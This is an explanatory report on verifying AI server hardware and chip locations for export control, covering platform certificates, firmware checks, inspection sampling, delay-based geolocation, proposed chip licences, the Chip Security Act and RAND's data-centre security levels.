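A platform certificate is a component list that the manufacturer signs and ties to a security chip in the machine, so that nobody can copy it to another server. To make its version in the NIST demonstration, Dell collects data on the components after assembly, and the server's BMC creates a pair of cryptographic keys. The private key stays in the server, and Dell's factory signs a certificate that contains the public key and the list of parts.

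The buyer's program needs no internet connection. It checks that the signature leads back to Dell, then sends the server a challenge that only the holder of the private key can answer. If either check fails, the program stops. Otherwise it takes an inventory of the parts and reports a mismatch for any listed component that someone has removed or replaced. The inventory includes the identity of the server's TPM, so a different server would still fail if someone moved the certificate and the BMC to it.

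HPE's program is open source and can start from its own disc image. This is sensible because the server's existing operating system could give the program false information. Seagate's hard drives provided stronger evidence by responding to a cryptographic challenge themselves, since a correct response is much harder to fake than a serial number.

The buyer still has to trust the manufacturer's factory and its signing key. A component that was already malicious when the factory made the list would get a valid certificate. The method would also miss changes that leave a part's identity intact, such as extra wiring on the motherboard. The HP laptops in the demonstration had a sensor that recorded when someone removed the cover, which helps but does not show what the person did.

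If a reseller adds GPUs or memory, the server no longer matches the factory's record. IETF's *Network Device Attestation Workflow* (2019), a draft standard for checking network equipment, suggests platform certificates for supply chains with resellers, and Diamond and colleagues let a reseller issue one. The buyer can then check that the server is as the reseller sold it, but has to trust the reseller.

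NIST's demonstration used laptops, general-purpose servers and a box of hard drives, but no AI servers, and some of the software was not yet a commercial product. Nvidia's data centre GPUs have their own signing keys, so a server maker could add the GPUs to a certificate. But a certificate, like an attestation report, does not show where the server is.

### Firmware reference values

Genuine parts can run altered firmware. To detect this, a buyer compares a hash of the machine's firmware with a reference value, the hash of the official version. The reference value has to come from the firmware's author, as the IETF draft requires. A buyer who calculated it from a newly delivered machine might record the hash of altered firmware as normal. The IETF (2024) has since published a standard procedure for network devices with TPMs.

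In the NIST demonstration, Seagate's drives signed the hashes of their own firmware. Seagate gave the correct values directly to the project's staff, and the developers built them into the checking program. A public list would be better because every customer could see the same values. An attacker who persuaded a manufacturer to sign a special version for one customer would then have to publish its hash or leave a mismatch with the list.

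An AI server has separate firmware in its BMC, GPUs, network cards and drives, and the buyer can't check the firmware of any component that lacks a reference value. The buyer also has to trust the firmware's author, because an official release that contains a backdoor still produces the expected hash. Something other than the firmware has to take the measurements, because malicious firmware can misreport itself, as iLOBleed did.

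### Caliptra

Caliptra is an open design for a root of trust that chip companies can build into processors, GPUs and storage drives. AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia founded the project. They decide major technical questions by a three-quarters vote, according to CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* (2025). Anyone can read the circuit design and firmware, suggest changes to them, or use them in a product.

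When a chip starts, it has to measure the code and settings it loads and pass the results to Caliptra. Caliptra stores these measurements and signs reports with a key that depends on a secret unique to that device, according to the CHIPS Alliance specification. Malicious firmware that loads later cannot change the record of what started. In October 2025, Microsoft's Bryankel (2025) announced Caliptra 2.1, which adds key management and cryptography meant to withstand quantum computers.

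Google uses Caliptra inside chip packages and its own Titan chip on the motherboard. Titan sits between the memory that holds the start-up code and the devices that load it, including the BMC and the main processor. An attacker who defeated one might still have to defeat the other.

Open designs make honest mistakes easier to find and let outsiders check the plans for a deliberate backdoor. Confirming that the factory followed those plans still requires a microscope inspection that destroys the chip. The buyer must also trust the company that added Caliptra to its product, because Caliptra will sign a false measurement if the main chip's permanent start-up code passes one on.

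### Independent review under SAFE

A correct hash shows that firmware is official, but official firmware often has many security vulnerabilities. In 2023 the Open Compute Project, an industry group that shares designs for data centre equipment, started a programme called SAFE to have outside security companies review firmware. *OCP S.A.F.E. How-to* (Kondziela, Dragusin and Anderson, 2025) explains the process from the point of view of NCC Group, one of the approved reviewers.

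The manufacturer gives the reviewer its schematics, design documents and source code. The reviewer works out which attacks the device should resist, then looks for flaws at one of three depths. The shallowest review covers flaws that could compromise a single component, the next adds interactions between components, and the deepest adds physical attacks. In one recent case, the reviewers tried to disturb a device's main chip so that it would skip the check on its start-up firmware, and quickly showed that such an attack was plausible.

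The manufacturer can fix flaws and request a retest before anything becomes public. Nothing becomes public unless the manufacturer requests it, but it must publish a short report to claim the programme's endorsement. Reviews do not end in a pass or a fail, so that report may list flaws that are still open. Open Compute Project's *OCP S.A.F.E. Program* nevertheless describes reviewed devices as "approved" and offers logos for them. A buyer should read the report, including how deep the review went, and give little weight to the logo.

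AMD, an early participant, prototyped a short report for its MI300X GPUs, according to Microsoft (2023). Intel also planned a demonstration that linked such reports to attestation. That link would let a customer's software refuse to use a server whose firmware no outsider had reviewed. NCC Group has reviewed Caliptra's own firmware under SAFE, using methods it had helped the programme define.

A SAFE review depends on the reviewer's skill and on how much the manufacturer discloses, though a reviewer can withhold the short report if it received too little information. A review of firmware would miss a trojan in the circuits. Each review also covers only one version, so every new release needs a follow-up. An operator who installs security fixes at once may therefore be running code that nobody outside the manufacturer has examined, but for most flaws that is probably better than leaving them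 unfixed a little longer to wait for the review.

### Apple's procedure for Private Cloud Compute

Apple's procedure is the most thorough that any company has described publicly. Its Private Cloud Compute servers handle AI requests that are too demanding for an iPhone or a Mac. Apple designs the chips in its original servers and writes the operating system, so it already has the design files and reference values that most buyers of AI servers have to request.

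According to Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, staff at the factory inventory each server's components and take high-resolution images of them before Apple seals the case and activates a switch that detects if it is opened. When the server reaches the data centre, several Apple teams check it again and compare data from independent sources, while an observer from outside the company monitors the process. Apple issues a certificate for keys that depend on a secret inside the server's chip only if the server passes. Customers' devices don't send data to a server without a valid certificate.

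Ernst & Young's *2026 Apple PCC SOC 3 Report* (2026) adds detail on the last step. Members of three separate Apple teams must take part before anyone can issue certificates, and the signing equipment is offline. Software runs five checks on each server, in batches that can include thousands, and any failure blocks the certificate. It also compares the server's running software with a public log of approved versions, and staff confirm that the signing equipment has issued nothing outside these joint sessions. A single corrupt employee would therefore find it hard to add an altered server to the fleet.

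The auditors concluded that Apple's controls were effective from May 2025 to April 2026. Their conclusion is better evidence than Apple's own description because they tested the controls. But an audit provides only what accountants call reasonable assurance, and the report lists determined, well-funded attackers among the limits on any such system.

Physical security is the weakest part of the evidence. Apple keeps some of these servers in colocation buildings and relies on three landlords, Digital Realty, Equinix and NEXTDC, to control who gets in. It expects them to have electronic locks, keep camera footage for 90 days and cancel a departing worker's access within 24 hours. Ernst & Young did not test whether they do, and Apple relies on reading the landlords' own audit reports once a year. The seals and tamper switches matter most in these buildings because Apple does not employ the guards.

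In 2026 Apple also began to run some requests on Google's servers, which use Nvidia GPUs and Intel processors. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* says the company keeps a ledger of all the Google hardware in the system, from which nobody can delete entries unnoticed. Components that could leak users' data need attestation from at least two roots of trust made by independent companies. Someone who stole an Intel attestation key, as researchers have done in the laboratory, would therefore need to defeat another company's chip too. The announcement doesn't mention imaging or sealed cases for these servers, and Apple said it would phase in the full protections over a summer preview. This version is the more realistic model for an ordinary company that rents Nvidia servers.

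Apple expects that a sophisticated attacker might get a few altered servers past its checks, so it hides which user each request comes from and lets only a small group of servers decrypt it. An attacker with one altered server could read a small share of requests but could not choose whose. These measures limit data theft but do not stop an attacker from using an altered server's computing power, although a handful of servers would not provide much.

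### How many servers to inspect

A buyer who cannot afford Apple's procedure for every server can apply a careful inspection to some of them. Suppose that an inspector picks 300 servers at random from 10,000. Any particular altered server has a 3 percent chance of being in the sample and a 97 percent chance of escaping. If 100 servers are altered, the chance that all of them escape is about

0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

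so the inspector finds at least one with a probability of about 95 percent. If only one server is altered, the probability is 3 percent.

| Altered servers out of 10,000 | Chance that inspecting 300 finds at least one | Inspections needed for a 95 percent chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 9,500 |
| 10 | 26% | About 2,600 |
| 100 | 95% | 294 |
| 1,000 | Over 99.9% | 29 |
| 5,000 | Over 99.9% | 5 |

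Sampling is therefore very good at exposing large-scale substitution. If smugglers had replaced half of a site's servers with replicas, five random checks would probably be enough to find one. The number of checks needed depends on the share of servers that are altered and hardly at all on the size of the site. About 300 inspections would also be enough for a site with 100,000 servers if 1 percent of them were altered.

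Sampling is close to useless against a single implant. Drawing a fresh sample of 300 every month for a year would require 3,600 inspections and raise the chance of finding it to only 31 percent. The sensible defence against one altered server is to limit what it can do, as Apple tries to.

A clean sample can also leave many altered servers undetected. If all 300 servers pass, the inspector can be fairly confident that fewer than 1 percent of the 10,000 are altered. But 1 percent is 100 servers with 800 GPUs, and 800 H100s are already above the US licence threshold for rentals to Chinese companies. Ruling out a hidden cluster of that size with more than 95 percent confidence would require a larger sample.

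These figures assume that the inspection never misses an altered server it examines. If it misses half of them, the chance of finding at least one of the 100 falls from 95 to about 78 percent. If it cannot detect the change at all, examining all 10,000 servers would find none of them. A larger sample would not have helped the officials who allegedly counted dummy servers in the Supermicro case.

The inspector also has to choose which servers to inspect, without warning the operator. Choosing purely at random isn't always best. Suppose ten altered servers all came through one reseller, in a delivery of 200. Fifty inspections spread across the whole site would find at least one of them about 5 percent of the time, but fifty within that delivery would do so about 95 percent of the time. Good delivery records can therefore save thousands of inspections, if the inspector has some reason to suspect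 the right reseller.

### Repairs and replacement parts

A repair can invalidate an earlier inspection, and technicians are often in a hurry. Guo and Tomlinson point out that one failed server can halt a training run that has been going for weeks, so an operator has a strong reason to put a machine back into use before anyone has checked the new part.

Legitimate repairs also produce the same warning as tampering. A program that compares the server with its factory certificate will report a mismatch whenever a listed part has been replaced. If 5 percent of servers had such a replacement in a year (an assumed but plausible figure), a sample of 300 would contain about 15 mismatches, and the inspector would have to explain each one from the repair records. The operator keeps those records, so a dishonest operator could enter an implant as a routine replacement.

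Diamond and colleagues allow for repairs by letting the owner create a new baseline, against which software can keep checking the server while it is in use. This works well if the owner verifies the new part before updating the baseline. If the technician who fitted the part also updates the baseline, later checks won't detect an implant in the part, because the altered server will match the new baseline.

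A safer rule is to treat a repaired server as a new delivery. The replacement part should have its own signature from the manufacturer, as Seagate's drives do, and someone other than the technician should run the checks and approve the new record. The removed part needs tracking too, because a GPU that an operator reports as broken can leave the building without arousing suspicion. Unless someone confirms by serial number that it reached the manufacturer or a recycler, someone else may end up using it.

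## Location checks and controls built into chips

An inspection shows where a chip was on the day of the inspection. A chip that can prove its identity over a network could be checked every hour, and its response time limits how far it can be from the computer checking it. In tests on rented GPUs, this method located machines to within tens or hundreds of kilometres, which is precise enough to tell Malaysia from China. But it cannot establish who is using a chip. Some proposals would also let an outsider limit or stop the chip, and Nvidia and China's internet regulator both regard such features as dangerous.

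### Distance from delay

The verifier, which could be a regulator or the chip's maker, runs a landmark server at a known location. As in attestation, the server sends the chip a fresh random number and the chip signs it with a key stored in its hardware, but the server also times the reply. The dummy servers in the Supermicro case could not have produced the signature.

Light travels through optical fibre at about 200 km per millisecond, and the signal has to go there and back:

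greatest distance = 200 km × round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2

A 10-millisecond round trip over ordinary optical fibre means the chip is within 1,000 km of the server. Signals travel about 50% faster over radio links and the newest hollow fibres, so a cautious verifier would allow 1,500 km.

For a chip declared to be in Johor, a landmark in neighbouring Singapore would work well. The nearest Chinese province, Hainan, is nearly 2,000 km from Singapore, so a reply within 10 milliseconds rules out Hainan and everywhere farther away. Checking chips in Vietnam is harder because Hanoi is less than 200 km from the Chinese border. Replies to a landmark there would have to arrive in under 2 milliseconds, and a correctly declared chip might miss that limit on a busy network.

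Only a fast reply helps establish where a chip is. Software, network cards and routers all add delay, and a dishonest operator can add more, so a slow reply could come from the next building or another continent. Satellite navigation is more precise, but its signals barely reach inside a data centre, and an operator could feed the receiver false ones.

### Tests on rented GPUs

For *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, two researchers rented GPUs and checked whether the hardware was where the providers said. They timed signals to a server with a B200 GPU from 169 devices around the world in RIPE Atlas, a public measurement network. They discarded one device because its reply was impossibly fast for its registered position. Timings from the other 168 placed the server within 44 km of the advertised data centre. The nearest device got its reply in 0.79 milliseconds,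 so the server could be at most 79 km from it.

For an older V100, 167 devices gave a position within 270 km of the declared site, a less precise result because the nearest useful device was farther away. In both cases, the measurements ruled out all 11 false locations that the researchers tried. A cruder test timed signals from a machine in Sofia to 30 fixed servers and could only place the machine within 3,168 km of one of the servers. That excluded New York and Singapore but not Reykjavik.

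These tests involved very few machines and no known attempt to cheat, so they are evidence about accuracy but not security. The timing signals for the B200 went to the server's network address, not to the GPU itself, so a provider that secretly forwarded jobs to a GPU in another country might have passed.

Other work on locating ordinary internet addresses has similar results. *BFT-PoLoc* (2024) describes a working service that is accurate to within 100 km over much of the area it covers. But *Secure Client and Server Geolocation Over the Internet* (2019) warns that someone who manipulates ordinary timing signals can fake a position to within a few tens of kilometres. Signed challenges make this much harder because only the key holder can answer them, but they don't stop an operator from adding delay.

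### How a smuggler could cheat

A smuggler could leave a small computer at the declared site to forward each challenge to the chip's real location. If the declared site were in Singapore and the chip were in Shenzhen, about 2,600 km away, the relay would add at least 26 milliseconds to the response time over ordinary fibre. A response limit of 10 milliseconds would expose the relay, but a limit of 40 might not. Verifiers have a reason to set a generous limit, because a strict one rejects chips at the declared site whenever the network is slow.

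In *5G CATS*, Rajaraman, Ladd and colleagues (2026) propose building a 5G radio into the GPU's package, so that the location challenge never passes through software the operator controls. They calculate that every millisecond between the fastest honest reply and the time limit can hide about 100 km of relay. In their simulations, the delays on ordinary 5G varied so much that a verifier could reject every relayed reply only when the relay was about 2,000 km long. A low-latency form of 5G reduced the gap to 2.6 milliseconds, which let the verifier reject every reply sent through a 300 km relay.

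The simulations had only one device on an otherwise empty network, and nobody has built such a GPU. Every approved site would also need a private 5G cell run by an independent carrier. A verifier probably doesn't need this much precision for Malaysia, which is far from China, but it would be more useful near a border.

A thief who extracted the chip's key, as researchers have done with Intel's attestation keys, would not need a relay, because a cheap computer in Johor could use the key to reply in place of a GPU in Shenzhen. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, suggest recognising each GPU by small physical differences instead of a key, and report up to 100 percent accuracy in small tests. The researchers who located the B200 also tested a fingerprint, based on how long each part of a GPU takes to reach its memory. It barely changed over six hours at full load.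 However, the two GPUs they told apart were different models, which is easier than telling one H100 from another. Measuring a B200's memory layout took about 2.5 seconds, far longer than a signal's journey, so such a measurement could not simply replace the signature in a timed reply.

The easiest way to evade a location check is to disconnect the chip. Burga, in *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, argues that this would at least arouse suspicion, because the chip would stop confirming that it was in a permitted place. This works only if the verifier expects regular reports and investigates when they stop. Chips also stop reporting for innocent reasons, such as repairs or a deliberately isolated network. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, add that the method cannot locate chips during shipping and storage. For example, the crated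 servers that inspectors found at Megaspeed's site would have sent no reports whether they were waiting for a power supply or waiting to be shipped elsewhere.

Avellar and Grunewald suggest another check, which would also work on chips that send no signal. The US government would pick serial numbers at random and give each owner 24 to 48 hours to send the chip to a nearby American embassy or trade office. Data centres already remove GPUs when they fail, and in one study of 1,056 A100s and H100s, about 0.45 percent needed replacing each year. The deadline would make it hard to bring a chip back from China in time. However, embassy staff would have to recognise replicas and swapped labels, and the government would need a register of who owns which chip.

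### The right place and the wrong user

Location checks are meant to detect diverted chips. They don't stop a Chinese company in Hangzhou from logging in to a GPU in Johor, because the chip is where its owner said it would be. ByteDance's planned 36,000 B200s in Malaysia would have passed every test described so far. Chinese companies probably got more computing from rental than from smuggling by early 2026, so even perfect location checks would not have reduced the larger of the two sources.

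Better location checks could make smuggled chips harder to hide, and so make renting through a front company more attractive. Avellar and Grunewald say that a chip's location, user and use each need a separate check. For rentals, they suggest that auditors examine how much capacity a cloud company has supplied to each customer. They rate the likely effectiveness of these audits as medium and that of delay-based location as high.

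Location evidence has some use against a dishonest provider, because an official who knows where the chips are knows which company to question. But the official still has to find the answer in contracts, payments and ownership records.

### Meters, licences and limits on linking

Other proposals concern what a chip does, regardless of its location. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) sets out the main ones, following a workshop with specialists in hardware security, machine learning and policy. None of these proposals requires a company to reveal its data or model.

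A usage meter would count a chip's operations or working hours and sign the total. It would expose an owner who listed working chips as idle or broken, but it would not identify the customer, and neither would power records.

Meters are less informative about any single workload. A US executive order, since revoked, required developers to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A cluster of 10,000 H100s running at 40 percent of their peak 16-bit speed would take nearly ten months to perform that many. Each chip's meter would record only a ten-thousandth of the total, so the verifier would also have to know which chips had worked together.

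Encrypted links between chips could leave evidence of how many belonged to the same cluster, because each chip would exchange keys with the ones it works with. A stricter version would block connections among more than a set number of chips. Burga mentions two alternatives: selling chips in fixed sets, and slowing the connections that lead out of each set. All of these measures would hinder training large models much more than running finished ones.

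An expiring licence would be the strongest control. The chip would contain a public key belonging to the licensing authority. The owner would obtain a signed licence for that chip, covering perhaps six months or a fixed amount of work, and load it into the machine. The chip would check the signature, track how much of the licence remained, and stop or slow down when it ran out unless the owner had loaded a new one. O'Gara and colleagues call this offline licensing, because the owner can load the licence without connecting the chip to the internet. A smuggled chip would work until its licence ran out. Shorter licences would therefore limit smuggling better, but they would give an honest owner more chances to be cut off by mistake.

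Rajaraman and colleagues combine a licence of this kind with their location check. Each time the chip passes the check, it receives a signed "execution lease", and it stops calculating if the lease expires before it passes again. The limit they chose rejects about one honest reply in a thousand, so the design has to allow for false alarms. An earlier scheme, PowerCATS, erased the chip's key after a failure, so false alarms would eventually have disabled honest chips permanently. With leases, an honest chip loses at most one lease period before it resumes. The verifier flags a chip only after nine failures in 1,000 attempts, and an honest chip would fail that often by chance in about one in a million such runs.

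Delay-based location could run largely on functions that advanced GPUs already have, but stronger controls would take longer. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), which considers such features for treaties, estimates that developing new, more secure chips would take two years or more. A separate security processor attached to existing chips might take one to two years to develop and another year to produce and install. Installing it would first require finding the existing chips, and owners of smuggled chips are unlikely to report them.

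### Nvidia's location software

Nvidia had built its own location software by December 2025 and was demonstrating it privately, according to Reuters' *Nvidia Develops Location Verification Tech for AI Chips* (2025). Customers can install it as an optional update, and it uses the GPU's confidential computing functions. Chinascope, summarising a Taiwanese news agency's report, says the software estimates a chip's position from communication delays with Nvidia's servers, about as accurately as ordinary internet location services. Nvidia originally developed it to help customers monitor their machines' performance.

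In September 2026, Avellar and Grunewald still described the location feature as under development, with Blackwell chips due to get it first. The main weakness of Nvidia's opt-in monitoring service is that the operator installs the reporting program and can disable or remove it, as Rajaraman and colleagues point out.

An optional program can help an honest owner prove that its chips have not moved, which could reassure a landlord or a lender. It is nearly useless for finding smugglers, because they will not install it. While reporting is voluntary, a missing report is also weak evidence of smuggling, because most chips that don't report will belong to owners who never signed up. A missing report becomes the red flag Burga describes only if the seller or the law requires every chip to report.

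### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act was introduced in Congress in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it unanimously in March 2026. The committee's version, as quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), would give the Commerce Secretary one year from the law's passing to require that exported chips have a "chip security mechanism" that can reveal whether someone has illegally diverted them to a "destination of concern".

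Despite its name, the mechanism need not be in the chip. Commerce could choose signals like those described above, or accept site inspections or, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), statements from companies. These options differ greatly in strength, since a smuggler can easily make a false statement. Rehman, who has no legal background, objects that the bill calls for "periodic" inspections without saying they must be random. This seems right, because an owner who knows the inspection date can borrow or fake the missing servers in time.

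The bill's contents have since moved into the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, signalled his support in early December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). On 8 December 2026 a senior House Republican released the defence bill's text, which includes language from the Chip Security Act, according to Hindustan Times' *New defence bill pushed in US with fresh China chip restrictions* (2026).

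Shepardson and Freifeld (2026), in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*, report that the bill would make businesses track their chips and that the House could vote within days. A former White House official told them it would also make the Commerce Department require licences for remote access to AI chips. If so, the bill would write into law something like the rule BIS issued in November, making the requirement harder for a later administration to drop. The bill had not become law as of 9 December.

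### The dispute over backdoors and kill switches

Supporters argue that location checks would make enforcement faster and cheaper. Rajaraman and colleagues cite Earthmade Computer, a Californian server business whose owner was arrested in October 2026, accused of smuggling more than $300 million worth of servers. In cases like this, investigators work backwards from shipping and payment records months or years after the chips have gone. A missed location report could alert them within days. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the firmware would cost under $1 million and the landmark servers $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, both small compared with the $450 million budget requested for BIS.

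Supporters also think location checks could help exporters. If the US government could tell where chips were, it would have less reason to restrict sales to a whole country to stop some buyers from smuggling. Burga wanted BIS to let companies in higher-risk countries buy up to 1,700 H100s a year without a licence if the chips had security features, and only 200 if they did not. The rule this proposal would have amended no longer exists, but the government could apply the same idea to the five countries where exports now need licences. Burga would not extend it to China, where the state has the skill and motive to defeat such features.

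The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Nvidia seems less doubtful. Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says Nvidia staff told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this". The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, quotes Nvidia as saying that software-based location checks are "technically feasible to develop". The group also objects to the trade associations' demand that the system be proven at global scale before it is required, because proving that would mean deploying it first. Introducing the system in stages, starting with a few high-risk countries, would be a reasonable answer to both sides.

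Nvidia objects in principle to backdoors and kill switches. It says its chips have neither and should have neither, because anyone who discovered such a feature, or stole the means to use it, could abuse it. In July 2025, the White House called for exploring location features on AI chips, and China's regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors in the H20, the weaker chip made for the Chinese market. Nvidia denied the allegation, and nobody appears to have published technical evidence for it. TRT World reports that security specialists think location checks are possible without weakening the chip or exposing customers' data.

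How far Nvidia's argument applies depends on whether an outsider can stop the chip or only receives a report.

| Design | What an outsider learns | Can an outsider stop the chip? |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's optional software | Rough location, while the owner keeps it running | No |
| Required delay check | Rough location | No |
| Usage meter | How much work the chip has done | No |
| Fixed limit on linking | Nothing after the sale | No, but the limit always applies |
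| Expiring licence | That the owner wants a renewal | Yes, by refusing it |
| Execution lease | Rough location | Yes, by withholding the next lease |

The argument is strong against licences and leases. A stolen licensing key could keep smuggled chips running, and anyone who blocked the delivery of licences could shut down legally held chips. In the design by Rajaraman and colleagues, a chip also stops if it loses its radio connection for long enough. One 5G cell might serve thousands of chips, so a person with a radio jammer outside the building could halt a data centre. Longer leases would reduce this risk but could also keep a diverted chip working for longer.

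The argument is much weaker against a plain location report. A report accurate to 100 km reveals little that the owner has not already told the seller, and a false report cannot turn anything off. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a way to reveal even less, in which the chip could time its own signals to a landmark without identifying itself and then certify only that it is in a permitted area.

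A foreign buyer may still worry that location reporting will come to be used to control the chips. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that reliable location reports could allow someone to deactivate chips in barred countries. Nvidia signs the firmware its GPUs run, so a buyer already has to trust that no future update will contain a kill switch. Publishing the reporting code and having an outside laboratory review each update would address some of this concern, but would not reveal a circuit hidden in the chip.

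*The Architecture of AI Leadership*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, warns that badly designed tracking could erode foreign trust in American technology. It also says that a draft of the Chip Security Act left open what would happen if someone compromised the secure hardware or faked the signals. Since researchers have already forged attestation reports, regulators would need to settle this before treating a location report as proof. A sensible approach would be to use the reports to choose which sites to inspect, and also to inspect a few sites whose reports show no problems.

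## Security standards and expert assessments

Inspectors can use a location report to find a building, but they also need a standard for judging whether it is well protected. Several expert groups have tried to define one since 2024. Their stricter requirements rule out ordinary colocation, mainly by forbidding operators to share a room with other customers or rely on the landlord's guards. These requirements also focus on outsiders who want to steal AI models, so they offer little protection against a tenant who rents chips under false pretences.

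### RAND's five security levels

Much of the later work builds on *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) by RAND, an American research organisation. It lists 38 ways to steal a model's weights, from guessing passwords to a military takeover of the building, and sets out five security levels (SL1 to SL5), each matched to a class of attacker. SL1 should stop amateurs, and SL2 should stop professional hackers who make a moderate effort. SL3 is aimed at criminal groups and disloyal employees, SL4 at the routine operations of leading intelligence agencies, and SL5 at the top-priority operations of the most capable states.

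RAND's researchers interviewed 32 people, including 14 senior staff of leading AI companies and six government specialists in information security. They looked for a real example of each attack, then asked the experts to rate from 1 to 5 how likely each class of attacker was to succeed with it against an average technology company. A defence generally belongs to the lowest security level whose attackers scored above 1 for the attack it prevents.

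These scores are informed judgement, and most experts commented on only a minority of the attacks. They largely agreed about ordinary hacking but gave very different answers about physical access, supply chains and recruited insiders, which matter most in a rented building. They also disagreed about the top two levels, SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. The lower levels therefore have firmer support. RAND offers all five levels as a guide for security teams, not as a certification standard.

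### What the upper levels require of a building

An ordinary cloud data centre with guards and a visitor log meets the physical requirements of SL2. The requirements become much stricter after that.

| Level | Access to the servers | Outside companies | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL3 | Two locked doors or guard posts on every route in; frequent sweeps for intruders (such as hourly) and for unauthorised devices (such as monthly) | No reliance on the building owner for security; no machines shared with other organisations | Reputable suppliers that the buyer has reviewed |
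| SL4 | Further approval needed even for two people together; no phones or laptops nearby | No access to the protected area | Audited source code for all hardware |
| SL5 | Armed guards; nobody works alone; frequent inspections (such as weekly) for drill holes and swapped cables | As for SL4 | Made in-house, or recommended by a highly trusted source such as the national security agencies |

SL3 already conflicts with ordinary colocation, where the landlord normally supplies the guards. A tenant that leases a whole building could hire its own guards, but a tenant with a few racks would have to persuade the landlord to let private guards patrol other tenants' aisles.

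SL4 requires the servers that hold the weights to be in a separate room rather than an open hall, away from untrusted devices and thin shared walls. RAND suspected that standard cloud services could not provide this. Banning third parties from the protected area would also leave repairs to the AI company's own staff, in data centres where hardware may fail every day. The source-code audit is even harder for a buyer to arrange, and RAND called GPUs and network cards a particularly large gap.

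Some of these measures would also protect computing power. Regular sweeps could find a device an intruder left behind, and a rule against working alone makes it harder to carry GPUs out. SL4 also limits how much data can leave the protected area, for example to 5 percent of the size of the weights per year. For a one-terabyte model, that is 50 gigabytes, or about 13 kilobits a second. An outsider who secretly trained a model of that size there would need 20 years to copy it out over the network. But a legitimate tenant would face the same limit, so a company could hardly run a rental business this way.

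RAND's framework is weakest against a dishonest chip owner. Its list of attacks includes an organisation whose leaders accept payment for covert access, but guards who work for those leaders will let in anyone the leaders approve.

In *Security*, a talk on data centre security, Thiergart (2025) estimated that most leading AI developers were finishing SL2 or moving firmly into SL3. Thiergart co-leads a group working towards SL5 and has talked to these companies, but she called the estimate her own, and it is now 18 months old. She also said that companies can't simply copy government practice because security clearances take too long, many of the technical staff are not US citizens, and strict limits on sharing information would slow research.

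### NIST's draft on the computing environment

Guo and Tomlinson's draft for NIST covers the servers, storage, management systems and the gateways through which users connect. It leaves the building, its power and cooling systems, the staff and the supply chain to a separate effort, so it covers little of a data-center landlord's own work.

The paper compares AI data centres with scientific supercomputers, for which NIST already had security guidance, and identifies threats that the differences create or worsen. Its main recommendation is "zero trust", which means checking every user, device and request, including those already inside the network. This suits a shared building because a technician who plugs in a laptop gets no automatic access. It offers much less protection against a paying customer who logs in with valid credentials but is working for someone else.

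The draft also recommends requiring human approval for actions with serious consequences and continuously monitoring whether a data centre meets its security requirements. Guo and Tomlinson think the monitoring results could build trust among users, operators and exporters. They could also help a chip seller decide whether to supply a site, but the draft does not specify what the seller would see.

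Public comment on the draft closed on 25 September 2026. The draft is an early step, and according to its conclusion, AI data centres still lack established security standards of their own.

### Gaps in the existing standards

The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) finds that none of the most common security standards suits a site for training advanced AI models, though many of their requirements remain useful. For example, traditional defences concentrate on traffic entering and leaving a building, but most traffic in a training cluster runs between its servers and moves too fast for many inspection tools. The management network also needs more protection, because an attacker who controls it could spread through the cluster.

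The study assumes that one company owns the site and one tenant uses it, which leaves out most of the problems of colocation. The foundation acknowledges that other forms of ownership make the task far more complicated. The technical gaps probably also exist in rented clusters, since they use the same equipment. But in a rented cluster the chip owner often runs the management network while the tenant's data is at risk, so the company that has to pay for better protection may not be the one that benefits.

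The Foundation for American Innovation recommends starting from NIST's existing controls for high-risk systems and adding requirements for AI. IAPS wants a new standard in phases, from current best practice up to defences against hostile states. Its study is more relevant to shared buildings because it covers how companies plan, build and run data centres. The study also prioritises weaknesses that several suppliers share responsibility for.

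A phased standard makes sense for landlords because many could probably meet a first phase soon, while a single standard set at SL5 would exclude almost all of them. The risk is that governments or customers treat a first-phase certificate as proof of much stronger security. IAPS points out that security is cheaper to include in a new building than to add later, so the upper phases shouldn't wait until the current construction boom is over.

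Work on several security levels has begun. The agenda for a NIST workshop (2026) lists talks on a RAND standard for SL3, a set of additional requirements for SL5, and a framework from NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* describes an effort by more than 50 participants, including data centre operators and chip suppliers, to write a standard for SL5. The Security Industry Association (2026) has published principles for the physical security of data centres and plans to base more detailed advice on them.

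It is less clear who would make landlords comply. The American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) says that the United States has not designated data centres as critical infrastructure, so no federal agency is responsible for leading the response to an attack on one. The rescinded diffusion rule would have tied chip exports to security conditions, and IAPS suggests that governments could tie them to a new standard in the same way. In a separate study of enforcement, RAND warns that overly strict requirements could keep small firms out of the market. Small colocation companies might face that problem first, because they would have fewer tenants to share the cost of guards and separate rooms.

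### A design for secure inference

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes a data center for running trained AI models at SL5. The design divides the system into isolated parts connected by data diodes, which let data travel in only one direction. Engineers would prove mathematically that the most important components and the rules for exchanging data between parts work as specified. Each component would have only the features it needs, which leaves fewer places for flaws.

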